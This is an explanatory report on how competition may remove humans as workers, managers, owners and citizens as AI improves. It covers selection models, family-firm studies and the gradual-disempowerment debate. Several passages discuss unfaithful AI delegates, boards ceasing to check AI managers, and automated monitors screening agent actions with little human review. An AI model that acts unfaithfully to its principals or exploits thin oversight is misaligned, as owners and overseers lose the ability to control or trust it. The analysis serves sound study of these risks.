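# Competition against humans as workers and managers, and against humans as owners and citizens

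## The positions people hold in organisations, and what selection against them means

Firms compete for customers and capital, and states compete for investment and military strength. Those that work faster or more cheaply tend to grow relative to the rest. So far, all of them have needed people to do the work and to decide what work to do. If artificial intelligence (AI) comes to do both better than people can, competition gives each organisation a reason to use AI instead, and puts those that don't at a disadvantage.

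That is the familiar argument about jobs. But people also own organisations, and as citizens they elect the governments that tax and regulate them. Some writers on AI risk think the pressure that removes human workers will in time deprive human owners and citizens of their influence as well. Others think it will affect people only in their jobs. The same person often holds several of these roles at once, so the disagreement is hard to follow unless the roles are kept separate.

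### A delivery firm and its people

In a fictitious example, a small delivery firm has 25 vans and €1 million of capital. A dispatcher plans the routes. A manager sets prices, signs contracts and hires drivers. A few dozen shareholders own the firm. Voters in the city where it works elect a council, which licenses the vans and bans deliveries before seven in the morning.

The dispatcher and the manager are *operators*, the people who do an organisation's work or make its running decisions, from clerk to chief executive. The shareholders are *owners* because they have a legal claim on the firm's assets and on whatever remains after it has paid its costs. They are also *principals*, which means that someone else is supposed to act for them. The person or AI system that acts for a principal is a *delegate*. The manager is the shareholders' delegate and the council is the voters' delegate, so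 voters are principals too, although they hold no shares. A *faithful delegate* does what its principal wants even when nobody is checking.

If a firm replaces a dispatcher who costs €60,000 a year with routing software that costs €10,000, it saves €50,000 a year. When a van breaks down, the software redraws the routes in seconds, which took the dispatcher twenty minutes. The dispatcher loses the wage, and the saving goes to customers, shareholders or the software's supplier, depending on who can bargain for it. Who has control barely changes, because the manager can still overrule or cancel the software.

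If an AI system then replaces the manager, the firm probably gains less from saving the salary than from being able to change prices by the hour and answer a tender on a Sunday night. More control is at stake here than at the dispatch desk. The shareholders keep the legal power to dismiss the system, but they must judge its work largely from reports it writes itself.

Suppose that a foundation in which no person holds a claim on the surplus (an *ownerless organisation*) buys all the firm's shares, or that an AI system does, if the law allows it. The vans still drive the same routes at the same speed and cost, but the new shareholder now appoints the manager and receives the *payout*, the part of the earnings that leaves the firm for its owners to spend. The firm itself gains only if the new shareholder takes less out of it than the old ones did.

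Suppose the council stops answering to the voters and takes its instructions from an appointed administrator. Night deliveries may become legal, and a licence may take a day instead of six weeks. But the firm's rivals in the city get the same relief, so none of them gains an advantage over the others. The voters never drew an income from the firm. They may lose some sleep because of night deliveries, but they also lose their say over local taxes and services and, above all, the power to vote the council out.

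One person can be the dispatcher, own a few shares through a pension and vote in the city. If they lose the job, they keep the shares and the vote, at least at first. But for most people the job is the main source of income. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) put labour's share of US national income at around 60%, and note that it has stayed there for over a century.

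### Title and control

*Title* is the legal claim to an asset and its income, whether or not the holder directs its use. *Control* is the practical ability to decide what happens to an asset or an institution, including the ability to replace whoever runs it. In American industry, different people came to hold title and control long before computers were in use.

In *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry*, Means (1931) argued that economists, who had distinguished only owners from managers, should treat control as a third concept. He defined ownership as having interests in an enterprise, control as having power over it, and management as acting on it. A child may own a business but have almost no power over it, while the guardian has the power but hardly any interest in the business. Means conceded that everyone in a firm has a little control, even the office boy,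 so he reserved the word for the major powers. In practice, he looked for whoever could actually choose the board of directors.

Controlling a company can require owning very little of it. Someone who holds just over half of a company, which holds just over half of another, controls the second with little more than a quarter of its capital, and each further layer halves the stake again. The Van Sweringen brothers built such a pyramid of railway holding companies, and by 1930 they controlled eight major railroads, with combined assets of over two billion dollars, through an investment of less than twenty million. Their money made up 51% of the capital of the company at the top and about a quarter of one per cent of the capital of a railway at the bottom. The other investors in that railway still owned their shares but had almost no control over it.

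The article grew into a book, *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), which Means wrote with the lawyer Adolf Berle. *The Invention of Corporate Governance*, a recent survey of the field, credits them with first documenting the separation of ownership and control empirically. It says managers may use the freedom this separation gives them to enrich themselves in deals with their own firm, slack, spend on perquisites, or expand the business beyond what is profitable. Later historians have doubted how general the separation was. *Is Berle and Means Really a Myth?* (Cheffins and Bank, 2009) accepts that the American pattern was far from uniform but still treats the separation as a fair reference point for large US companies. This report needs only the fact that the separation exists, because it shows that people can hold title to a company for decades while others make the decisions.

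Means remarks that a person can own a firm without doing anything, but can hardly manage one that way. When an owner does act, for instance by giving the manager directions, Means counts the act as management. This distinction bears directly on the competitive argument. Suppose the delivery firm's shareholders insist on approving every contract above €20,000, and the firm loses tenders while they deliberate. The delay comes from what they do as managers. They could drop the approvals and keep every share, though they would give up some control and might find it hard to recover.

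*The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) defines owning an asset as holding the *residual right of control*, which is the right to decide whatever contracts leave open about it. Somebody must hold this right because no contract can cover every contingency, and an owner has it even without doing any work. In the paper's example, a publisher has paid a printer for a fixed number of copies of a book, and then learns that a further print run would be profitable. The contract doesn't cover a further run, so the owner of the press can refuse it, and can therefore demand a larger share of the gain.

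The same is true of the delivery firm's arrangement with its routing software. The contract covers parcels, but then the river floods and the city offers good money for vans to carry sandbags. Operating an asset, however completely, does not transfer the residual right, so software that plans every route has no right to accept or decline the offer unless its supplier also owns the vans.

Grossman and Hart differ from Means on ownership and control mostly in their use of words. They say they do not distinguish the two, but they are describing a right, which in a company the shareholders hold as a group and delegate to the board. Means asked who was in a position to use the power. An AI manager could leave the shareholders' right intact on paper and still leave them unable to exercise it, because they no longer understand the business well enough to notice which decisions are open.

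Shareholders also want different things, which complicates the idea of a delegate faithful to them. The chapter *The Separation of Ownership and Control* traces a second notion of separation to the economist Irving Fisher, in which the firm's only goal is to maximise its own value, regardless of what individual shareholders want. A shareholder who lives beside the firm's depot and would pay for quiet is treated the same as one who lives abroad. A machine that is perfectly faithful to people as shareholders may therefore do things that many of them, as residents, would not want.

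### Selection among firms

*Selection* is the process by which organisations with some feature grow, survive or attract imitators more than those without it. No one has to intend the result. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, when only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road that is can predict who will still be moving tomorrow, even if none of the travellers knew. Similarly, profitable firms survive and loss-making ones disappear, whatever their managers were thinking. Alchian likens imitation to heredity, innovation to mutation, and positive profits to natural selection.

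In his own example, wages rise and every businessman tells a researcher that he has not adjusted his workforce. Firms that already used less labour relative to capital now have lower costs and a better chance of surviving, so the average firm comes to employ fewer people per machine even though no firm has changed. In the same way, an industry could lose its dispatchers without any manager deciding to replace one.

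A firm only has to do better than its actual competitors, so employing dispatchers is no handicap if they all do. Selection against a human position can begin only when some organisation does without it. Luck also matters a good deal. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians toss coins in pairs until the players in each pair are level. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing, by chance alone. A few thriving firms without managers would therefore prove little about managers, unless we knew how many firms had tried doing without them. The economist Sidney Winter later objected that successful behaviour must also persist and pass from firm to firm before selection can work on it, and that selection is weak when competition is weak.

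How fast does all this go? Alchian described relative growth only in words, but the arithmetic is short. The €50,000 that the delivery firm saves on dispatch is 5% of its capital. If the firm spends the whole saving on new vans, and these earn what the old ones did, it grows 5 percentage points a year faster than an identical rival with a dispatcher. (If it pays the saving out to shareholders, it has no growth advantage at all.) Let *s* be the market share of all firms without a dispatcher and *a* their advantage in growth. Both types grow exponentially, so the ratio between them, *s*/(1 − *s*), grows exponentially at the rate *a*. In logarithms:

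ln[*s*(t) / (1 − *s*(t))] = ln[*s*(0) / (1 − *s*(0))] + *a*·t

The left-hand side is the *log-odds* of the type's market share, and it rises by *a* each year. At a share of 1% the log-odds are ln(1/99), or about −4.6, and at 50% they are zero. With an advantage of 5 points, the new type therefore takes 4.6/0.05, or about 92, years to grow from 1% to 50%. With an advantage of 50 points, it takes about 9. Growing from 50% to 99% takes the same time again. For the delivery firm, an advantage of 50 points would mean saving €500,000 a year. It could not save that much on a dispatcher's salary, but it might on the drivers' pay.

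Copying shortens the wait. Suppose firms with dispatchers switch to software at a yearly rate of *k* times *s*, so they switch more often the more they see others doing it. Then the log-odds rise by *a* + *k* each year, and an advantage of 5 points with a *k* of 0.45 gives the same nine years as an advantage of 50 points with no copying. When a firm copies, its dispatcher loses a job but its shareholders keep a going concern, whereas if it fails because it would not copy, the shareholders lose their capital too. If newcomers start the winning firms, the old shareholders may own no part of them, which adds to *leakage*, the share of newly created wealth that goes to parties other than the existing owners.

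The old type can also grow while its share falls. If it grows at 3% a year and the new type at 8%, its share takes 92 years to fall from 99% of the market to half, and by then it is nearly sixteen times as large. Kulveit and colleagues make a similar distinction between relative disempowerment, in which people stay wealthy but count for less and less in the economy, and absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs.

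### Four questions, and who disputes the answers

Whether competition removes people from a given position depends, then, on the answers to four questions.

1. Does the human's presence cost the organisation anything? If not, *a* is zero and there is nothing to select against.
2. How much does it cost, measured as growth forgone? A salary is easy to count, a slow decision less so.
3. How fast do the losers disappear? A firm with loyal customers and no debts can lose market share for decades before it closes, and states seldom close at all.
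4. Can the humans block the change? A law that requires a human dispatcher in every firm removes the variation that selection needs, as long as it reaches all the competitors.

Writers on AI risk give different answers for owners and citizens. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch described a "production web" in which competitive pressure pushes companies to automate their managers and then their workers, until boards can no longer tell whether the companies serve anyone and humanity loses control of them. Paul Christiano, who works on making AI systems do what their users want, replied that year that a company run by faithful delegates would go on benefiting its shareholders, so the scenario must depend on unfaithful ones. Carl Shulman, also an AI risk researcher, added that governments with honest AI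 advisers would foresee the danger and have the power to stop it. Critch answered that boards would themselves stop checking on their AI managers to keep pace with one another.

In 2025, Kulveit, Duvenaud, Krueger and their co-authors gave the name *gradual disempowerment* to the hypothesis that humans lose influence step by step as machines replace them in the economy, culture and the state, without any coordinated seizure of power. They argue that economies and states have served people reasonably well because they depended on people's labour, and that making each AI system faithful to its designers would not be enough to replace that dependence. Tom Davidson objected in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which he labelled as rough notes, that people who lose their wages can still own capital, and that he saw no reason why competition should push AI systems to own it instead.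 He expects power to become concentrated among a few humans. He thinks it possible that all humans lose power even though their AI systems are faithful, but about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by unfaithful AI.

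## How competition removes human workers and managers

Writers who disagree about owners and citizens mostly start from the same premise, that AI may come to do most work better and more cheaply than people do. A firm would then replace all its human operators in stages. First, the machine's cost per unit of output falls below the wage for the same unit. Then the remaining people slow the machines down and add mistakes of their own. Finally, firms that drop these people grow faster than the rest, or the rest copy them.

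### When the machine costs less than the wage

The delivery firm's dispatcher plans 25 routes a day on 250 days a year, so at €60,000 a year each route costs €9.60 to plan. Software at €10,000 a year cuts that to €1.60, but the comparison has to include mistakes. Suppose the dispatcher makes none, and each failed route costs the firm €300 in late parcels. If one software route in fifty fails, mistakes add €6 per route, and the software is still cheaper at €7.60. If one in thirty fails, the software is more expensive, at €11.60. A modest gain in reliability can therefore decide whether the dispatcher keeps the job, even if the software's price stays the same.

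Capable AI can also be expensive. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by August 2026 the company's median researcher was using more than $600 of AI computing a day, at the prices outside customers pay, and the heaviest tenth of users more than $7,000. OpenAI spends this on top of the researchers' salaries.

Cheaper output may create jobs. If software lets one dispatcher handle 100 vans instead of 25, and lower prices bring in more than four times as many parcels, the industry needs more dispatchers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) notes that higher productivity can raise or lower employment in an occupation, depending partly on how strongly demand responds. But higher demand helps dispatchers only while each additional van still needs some of a dispatcher's time.

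### Errors and delays in a mixed team

Suppose the firm keeps the dispatcher to review the software's routes. The software gets a fraction *e* of them wrong. The dispatcher repairs a fraction *c* of the wrong routes and, with the best intentions, spoils a fraction *f* of the right ones. After the review, the share of wrong routes is

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

With *e* at 10%, *c* at 50% and *f* at 2%, the review cuts the error rate from 10% to 6.8%. If better software lowers *e* to 1%, the same dispatcher, working just as carefully, raises the error rate from 1% to about 2.5%, because the review now spoils more correct routes than there are wrong ones to fix.

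Experiments with earlier AI systems fit this pattern. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. It tended to do better where the person was stronger than the AI, and worse where the AI was stronger. It also showed losses on tasks that involved making decisions, and did better on tasks that involved creating content. The experiments predate mid-2023, so they are weak evidence of what current systems can do. But if these results still hold, adding a person will make the result worse on more tasks as AI improves.

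Delay is easier to calculate. Let the software take time *m* for each step of a job, and let it wait after every *k* steps while a person spends time *h* checking. The average time per step is

*m* + *h*/*k*

Suppose software takes 1 second per step (*m*), and a person spends 10 minutes (*h*) checking its work after every 100 steps (*k*). A hundred steps then take 100 seconds of machine time and 600 seconds of checking, an average of 7 seconds per step, compared with 1 second without the check. Software ten times as fast would reduce this only to 6.1 seconds. With the original software, the firm could check at most once every 6,000 steps to keep the average within 10% of the unchecked time.

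Under what computer engineers call Amdahl's law, speeding up one part of a process leaves the slower parts to limit the overall pace. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, human review became the constraint as the company's AI wrote more of the code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

The formula assumes that the software has to wait for each review. If it can carry on without waiting, six reviewers working in parallel would keep up with it, and the employer pays six wages instead of losing time. That works for checking yesterday's invoices, but not for a negotiation in which each offer depends on the last. Where the software does have to wait, a pay cut won't save the reviewer's job, because even a dispatcher who checked routes for free would add six seconds to every step.

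### What *Gradual Disempowerment* claims about work

Kulveit and colleagues argue that earlier technologies either made people more efficient or took over narrow tasks, which left people free to move on to more complex ones. A calculator does the arithmetic, for example, but a person still has to know what is worth calculating. AI may take over the complex tasks as well as the narrow ones in nearly every field of mental work, leaving people with no more complex tasks to move to. They expect labour's share of national income to gradually fall towards zero.

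They name four incentives that would drive the change, of which competitive pressure is the most important here. They expect AI systems eventually to make better and faster decisions about investment, supply chains and the use of resources, so that firms that insist on strict human oversight fall behind, "potentially to the point of becoming uncompetitive". AI is also easier to scale up, because a firm can copy a trained system for the cost of the computing power, while a human expert takes years to train. Employers must observe minimum wages and safety rules and pay social contributions for their staff, but few such obligations apply to AI systems. And if people expect machines to take over a skill, fewer of them will learn it and fewer firms will teach it, which makes the machines harder to do without.

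The claim about oversight is the delay formula in words, so its strength depends on how often the firm has to decide. A human who approves every price change slows a parcel company a great deal if prices change by the minute. But the same company may build a new depot only once in five years, and managers who take a month over that choice delay the company very little. So competition should push people out of frequent, routine decisions well before large, rare ones, and senior managers can stay human longer than middle managers. Kulveit and colleagues don't estimate how large the disadvantage of human oversight is for either kind of decision.

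### Programmers under pressure

Software companies adopted AI early and keep detailed records, so they offer the best view of the process so far. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked them to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests, which are changes to a program that go in after colleagues review them. The study compared each developer's output before and after they first used AI, and accounted for general trends using colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same months.

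The company approached its target in the tenth month. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising with practice. By the end, the company was labelling about 90% of pull requests as written by AI. Each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle as before, and automated review soon covered more of them than human review did. The remaining human reviews were increasingly approvals without a comment. Yet developers did not have to undo or repair changes more often than before.

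This looks like an example of the delay formula. Nobody set out to remove the human check, but it declined as the volume grew, and neither measure of quality got worse. The study is limited as evidence about competition because it counts pull requests, not jobs or profits. The developers chose when to start using AI and how much, so the size of the effect is uncertain, and the company set no limit on their use of the tools, which makes it an unusually favourable case. He and colleagues also mention the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, which dismissed engineers who would not adopt AI tools. Coinbase was selecting for AI use among its own staff before competition could eliminate firms that didn't use it.

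Checking AI's work can also take longer than checking a colleague's. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a paper on AI-written pull requests, cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-written code than on code written by people. Interviews in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) suggest that the growing backlog of changes leads developers to try AI review, but the results do not show that AI review clears the backlog. Between 39% and 46% of the developers surveyed had AI draft comments that a person then worked on, and between 13% and 23% let it comment on its own.

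Anthropic has tried to measure how much of its own research AI carries out. Its index, described in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, runs from zero, where AI plays no part, to five, where AI works with no human involved. At level four, AI "leads", which means it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic put 26% of its AI research and development at this level in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. It put none at level five. Anthropic built the index from internal messages and documents, so the figures depend on how it classified its own work.

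The same disclosure shows how little of AI agents' work people may check. Anthropic's agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, made more than a billion decisions in August. An automatic monitor screened every action first and blocked about one in 47,000. A second automated system flagged about 100,000 records of agents' work each week and passed about 50 of them to people, or one record for roughly every 4.5 million decisions. Researchers also supervise the agents they start, but no organisation could run at that speed if people had to approve each action.

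### How much the machines still need people

OpenAI's agents still needed human help, according to its figures from September 2026. On tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half of the agents' successes over the previous six months involved at least one human intervention. By mid-August, agents were working 3.1 workdays for every human workday, but very little of what they wrote was high-level planning, and people still decided which ideas to pursue. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend more and more of their time on the tasks that are hardest to automate.

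AI agents have taken over some human work. Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken down, but attendance fell in 2026 as agents learned to do the troubleshooting. One team stopped holding them and turned to improving its systems, and its members kept their jobs. Newcomers may find it harder to get work. Noam Brown, a senior OpenAI researcher, told The Information that he would choose the company's GPT-5.6 model over a human research intern for most tasks.

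Progress has not grown as much as code output, either. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa of METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, points out in a note giving only his own opinion that this does not mean eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job (Kwa 2026). His models imply that coding agents have more than doubled what a researcher gets done, if the new code is as good as the old.

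METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's research from the inside. The scores of Anthropic's models had been rising at about 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Staff who used the best internal model thought it made them about twelve times as productive. The two figures measure different things over different periods, but the gap suggests that workers' impressions of their own speed-up are a poor guide to what the organisation gains. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, used largely as an assistant to human researchers, and saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment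 of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

### Young workers and everyone else

If competition were already removing many people from their jobs, payroll records should show it. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used monthly records on 3.5 to 5 million workers, up to June 2026, from ADP, which runs payrolls for many American employers. They ranked occupations by exposure to AI, meaning how many of their tasks AI could help with or do. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment had fallen by about 11% since November 2022 in the most exposed two fifths of occupations and grown by about 10% in the other three fifths. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81), though about half of that gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations.

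The gap came mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, and much less from dismissals. It appeared where people use AI mostly to replace human tasks, while employment was steady or rising where they use it mostly to support a worker. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6%. Beginners' tasks are often ones a textbook can teach and a supervisor can check, which may be why AI takes them over first.

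Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe the gap but do not claim to have shown that AI caused it. Exposed occupations had sometimes diverged from the rest before ChatGPT appeared, and the gap is smaller after adjusting for education and in national surveys. Fortune (2026) reports that when the first version of the paper came out in 2025, economists at Google attributed the gap to interest rates. That explanation has become harder to defend because the gap kept widening long after rates peaked. The main sample also includes only firms that stayed in the data throughout, so it can show firms changing whom they hire but provides little evidence of selection in Alchian's sense, where firms of one kind drive out another.

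Humlum and Vestergaard found even less effect in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), which linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in eleven exposed occupations to official records of pay and hours. They found no significant effect of AI chatbots on either, and could rule out effects larger than about 1%. Their surveys date from 2023 and 2024, before capable agents were in wide use. In the survey cited in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a third of organisations expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, and almost half expected little or no change.

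The evidence that AI can take over tasks is much stronger than the evidence that many people have lost their jobs to it. There is hardly any evidence that it has replaced managers. The forecast in *Gradual Disempowerment* could still be right, because it concerns machines that can do the whole job, and with most machines so far, people still have to do part of it.

### Why some posts stay human

A law can keep a person in a job even if a machine would do it better. Delaware, the legal home of many large US companies, requires every director to be a natural person. EU rules require most road hauliers to name a natural person as transport manager, who must run the transport side "effectively and continuously" (small vans that stay within one country are largely exempt). But it is much harder to require that person to be attentive. A transport manager can satisfy an inspector while taking only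 a minute to approve whatever the software proposes, and Critch expects boards to treat their AI managers in much the same way.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal made the airline compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. It rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A firm is therefore liable whether a person or a machine makes the mistake, and liability gives it a reason to keep a human check only if the check prevents enough losses to pay for itself. Ten minutes of a reviewer's time at €30 an hour costs €5. If one check in a thousand stops an error, that error must cost more than €5,000 to justify the checks. An error in a dose of medicine can easily cost that much, but an error in a parcel route is unlikely to. If the machine improves until only one check in 100,000 stops an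 error, the error must cost more than €500,000.

Customers may also prefer to deal with a person. Someone might pay an extra euro for a courier who knows which neighbour takes in parcels, and a firm that earns this euro can afford higher costs than its rivals. This preference protects only the workers customers notice, and few customers have ever met the dispatcher. It also depends on customers having the extra euro, which is less likely once they have lost their own wages.

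### The four questions for operators

Organisations pay operators a wage and wait for them to do their work. Once the machine is better than the operators, they may also add more errors than they remove. Operators can offer to work for less, but lower wages don't reduce the delays or the errors.

The growth the firm gives up by keeping a human differs widely between jobs. If the delivery firm pays 25 drivers €40,000 each, their wages come to €1 million a year, as much as its capital. Replacing them with driverless vans at half the cost could raise its annual growth rate by 50 percentage points, ten times the gain from replacing the dispatcher. A manager's salary is also small relative to the firm's capital, so the case for replacing human managers depends on how much business the firm loses because they decide slowly, which nobody has measured well.

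Jobs can disappear much faster than firms do, because losing firms can quickly copy the winners. The developers in He and colleagues' study took up AI within months. Where dismissals are costly, a firm can stop hiring instead. If a tenth of its staff leave every year and it replaces none, half are gone in under seven years. This may be starting to happen to the young Americans in the ADP records, although firms so far seem to have reduced hiring of them rather than stopped it.

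Operators have little power to block the change within their own firm. If the dispatchers at one company refuse to work with the software, its customers can switch to another company. A union or licensing rule that covers the whole industry is more effective, until firms it doesn't cover can offer the same service. Only a law can bind every competitor in a country, and the dispatchers have to act as voters to get one.

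## Why the same pressure does not directly reach owners

Firms pay operators, wait for them and correct their mistakes. A shareholder who never contacts the firm requires none of this, so competition for customers gives the firm no reason to prefer a different shareholder. This is the main argument for expecting people to keep owning firms in which they no longer do anything.

### The argument in four steps

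1. A shareholder is not an input to production. The firm needs capital, but once someone has paid for the shares, it can use the money without ever hearing from that person again.
2. Two firms with the same machines and different shareholders therefore have the same costs. They also work at the same speed and make the same mistakes.
3. Customers choose a firm for its price, speed and quality, so competition in the product market cannot tell the two apart.
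4. Selection needs a difference to act on. Without one, firms with human shareholders do not lose market share for having them.

Two hypothetical delivery firms each have €1 million of capital, 25 driverless vans and the same AI manager. Forty retired people own the first firm, and none of them has opened an annual report in years. An AI system owns the second, assuming the law allows it. Each firm delivers 500,000 parcels a year at a cost of €3.60 per parcel and charges €3.80, so each earns €100,000, or 10% of its capital.

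If the second firm cuts its price to €3.65, the first can match it, and both then earn €25,000. The retired shareholders and the AI owner have each lost three quarters of their income. If both firms reinvest the same fraction of their earnings, the growth advantage *a* in the log-odds formula is zero, and each firm keeps its half of the market indefinitely.

Investors care more than customers do about who owns a firm. A bidder who could run the vans better might offer the forty shareholders more than their shares are worth under the present manager. The dispatcher gets no such offer when software takes over the job, because a dispatcher cannot sell the job. So even when competition does move a firm to a new owner, the old owner is normally paid for it.

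### Davidson's and Christiano's versions

Tom Davidson doubts that competition favours AI owners over human ones. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he writes that he could compete by letting his AI systems make as much money for him as possible "with 0 oversight or need to check in with me". A human owner who does this does not slow his systems down, because they never have to wait for him.

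Kulveit and colleagues infer from the loss of wages that people will lose economic influence. Davidson points out in reply that income which no longer goes to workers goes to the owners of capital, who are also people. Full automation would shift labour's share of national income to these owners, and none of it to machines.

Davidson does think AI systems could save money if they had property rights and earned wages. But he thinks their wages might fall to little more than the cost of running them, since anyone can add AI workers by building more computers, and governments could tax the remainder at more than half. People might also give AI systems property out of sympathy, though competition would not force them to. He is still not optimistic about most people's prospects, since only a small fraction of humanity owns much capital.

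In his exchange with Andrew Critch about the "production web", Paul Christiano argued that a company faithful to its shareholders would also automate fully, join the same network of trades and produce about as efficiently as any other. He agreed that competition makes firms produce and reinvest a great deal, but he thought this left open what happens to the proceeds. He asked at what point a faithful firm would start using its resources against its shareholders' interests.

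Christiano saw two ways the story could continue. The chief executives might be unfaithful, or hand over to others who are, in which case the delegates are at fault. Or they might want to benefit people but find that doing so made their firms uncompetitive, in which case he said Critch should name the trade-off. Christiano could not see why a firm couldn't accumulate resources as its rivals do and still let its shareholders decide how to use them.

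Critch answers that boards would stop checking on their AI managers. The danger he describes is a loss of control, and it does not make human shareholders a cost. But his answer shows that Davidson and Christiano both assume AI managers would hand over the profits without being watched. Owners who exercise no oversight get the profits only if that assumption holds.

### Owners who stopped managing

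For generations, families have hired outsiders to manage the firms they own. These firms are the closest thing to a test of whether owners can stop working in a business without harming it.

*Inside the Family Firm* (Bennedsen, Nielsen and colleagues, 2006) studied 5,334 changes of chief executive in Danish limited companies between 1994 and 2002. In a third of them, the successor was related to the predecessor by blood or marriage. Operating return on assets (profit before interest and tax divided by the book value of assets) fell by about 1.4 percentage points in firms that chose a relative, compared with firms that chose an outsider. The average firm's return was 6.5%.

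A simple comparison like this can mislead, because a healthy firm may feel safe appointing a relative while a firm in trouble looks for an outsider. The study therefore compared firms by the sex of the departing chief executive's first child, which is close to random. A relative took over in 39.0% of cases if the first child was a boy and 29.4% if it was a girl. The two groups of firms were alike in size, age and profitability before the handover. Afterwards, returns were 0.8 to 1.2 percentage points lower at the firms with first-born boys.

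Having a first-born boy changed who took over in only about one firm in ten. For the average to move that much, the loss in those firms must have been roughly ten times as large. The paper's main estimates by this method are at least six points, though the figure in its abstract is at least four. A separate estimate, based on firms whose chief executive had died, is 3.7. The direction of the effect is therefore fairly clear, but its size remains uncertain.

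Bennedsen and colleagues tested whether outsiders do better only because they tend to arrive when a more efficient company buys the firm. They looked only at firms where someone from the departing family stayed on the board, and appointing a relative hurt performance there by almost the same amount. This suggests that the benefit came from the outside manager rather than a new owner, although the study had no detailed data on ownership and treated the board seat as a sign that the family was still involved.

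There are also signs of selection. Among the less profitable firms, those run by relatives were more likely to go bankrupt or be liquidated. But this selection is slow. Even if firms with outside managers could reinvest their entire six-point advantage, they would need about 77 years (4.6/0.06) to grow from 1% of the market to half, and interest and taxes would make it longer. A family that enjoys having a relative as chief executive can therefore pay for that preference out of its own profits for a long time.

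Bloom and Van Reenen (2007), in *Measuring and Explaining Management Practices across Firms and Countries*, separated owning a firm from running it. They surveyed managers at 732 medium-sized manufacturers in the United States, Britain, France and Germany, and scored each firm on 18 practices, such as how it tracks performance and whom it promotes. Firms with higher scores were more productive, more profitable and more likely to survive.

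On a standardised scale, firms in which the founder's heirs were together the largest shareholder scored 0.14 higher than other firms if they had an outside chief executive. The standard error was 0.09, so this could be chance. Such firms scored almost the same (0.01 lower) if a relative was chief executive, unless he got the job because he was the eldest son, in which case they scored another 0.41 lower (standard error 0.12).

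Both studies suggest that choosing a manager by birth harms a firm. The Danish firms did worse under relatives in general, and the manufacturers only under eldest sons, but these results are consistent because the Danish method measures the effect only in firms that appoint a relative because the first child is a boy. Neither study finds that family ownership alone harms a firm.

Many families had stopped managing the firms they owned. Heirs were the largest shareholder in 32% of the German firms but also supplied the chief executive in only 11%, so about two thirds of these families had left the job to someone else. In Britain the figures were 31% and 23%. Firms that reported many competitors were about four percentage points less likely to have an eldest son in charge than firms that reported few, although the estimate is only borderline significant. This is roughly what one would expect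 if competition works against owners as managers. But this kind of survey counts only families that still own their firm, so it cannot show how many hired a manager and later lost the business.

Later research is less clear-cut. *Family Firms and Contractual Institutions* (2019) describes the evidence on family ownership as mixed, though several studies find that it raises a firm's value, especially where the founder is chief executive. The evidence against family management is more consistent, and a 2018 study by Lemos and Scur extended it to developing countries. A commentary on a follow-up by Bloom and Van Reenen, *How Management Practices Differ Across Firms and Countries*, concludes that separating ownership from control looks harmless to companies, or even helpful. Founder-run firms scored well below average on management in that follow-up, despite the studies linking founder chief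 executives to higher firm value. Founders may be good for a company's market value even when its day-to-day management is poor, or the samples may differ.

### What family firms cannot tell us about machines

The families in these studies handed the running of their firms to human managers. An outside chief executive works at a pace the board can follow, has a reputation to lose and can be sued or sent to prison. A dissatisfied family can dismiss him and hire one of many others with similar training. Owners may be unable to judge an AI manager's work, and dismissing it may not change much if every available replacement comes from the same supplier.

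The studies compare managers whom owners appointed, so they support the claim that owners can leave management to others. They do not test whether human owners would compete successfully against machine owners, because none of these firms competed with a machine that owned shares.

Owners may also need to pay attention. Bloom and Van Reenen mention a long-standing theory that family ownership might help because a family with a large stake watches its managers more closely than thousands of small shareholders do. If that explains the slightly higher scores, the evidence favours owners who don't manage but do pay attention. The forty retired people who never open a report would then be in a weaker position than a German family with an outside chief executive and two cousins on the board.

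### Hansmann's theory that forms of ownership compete

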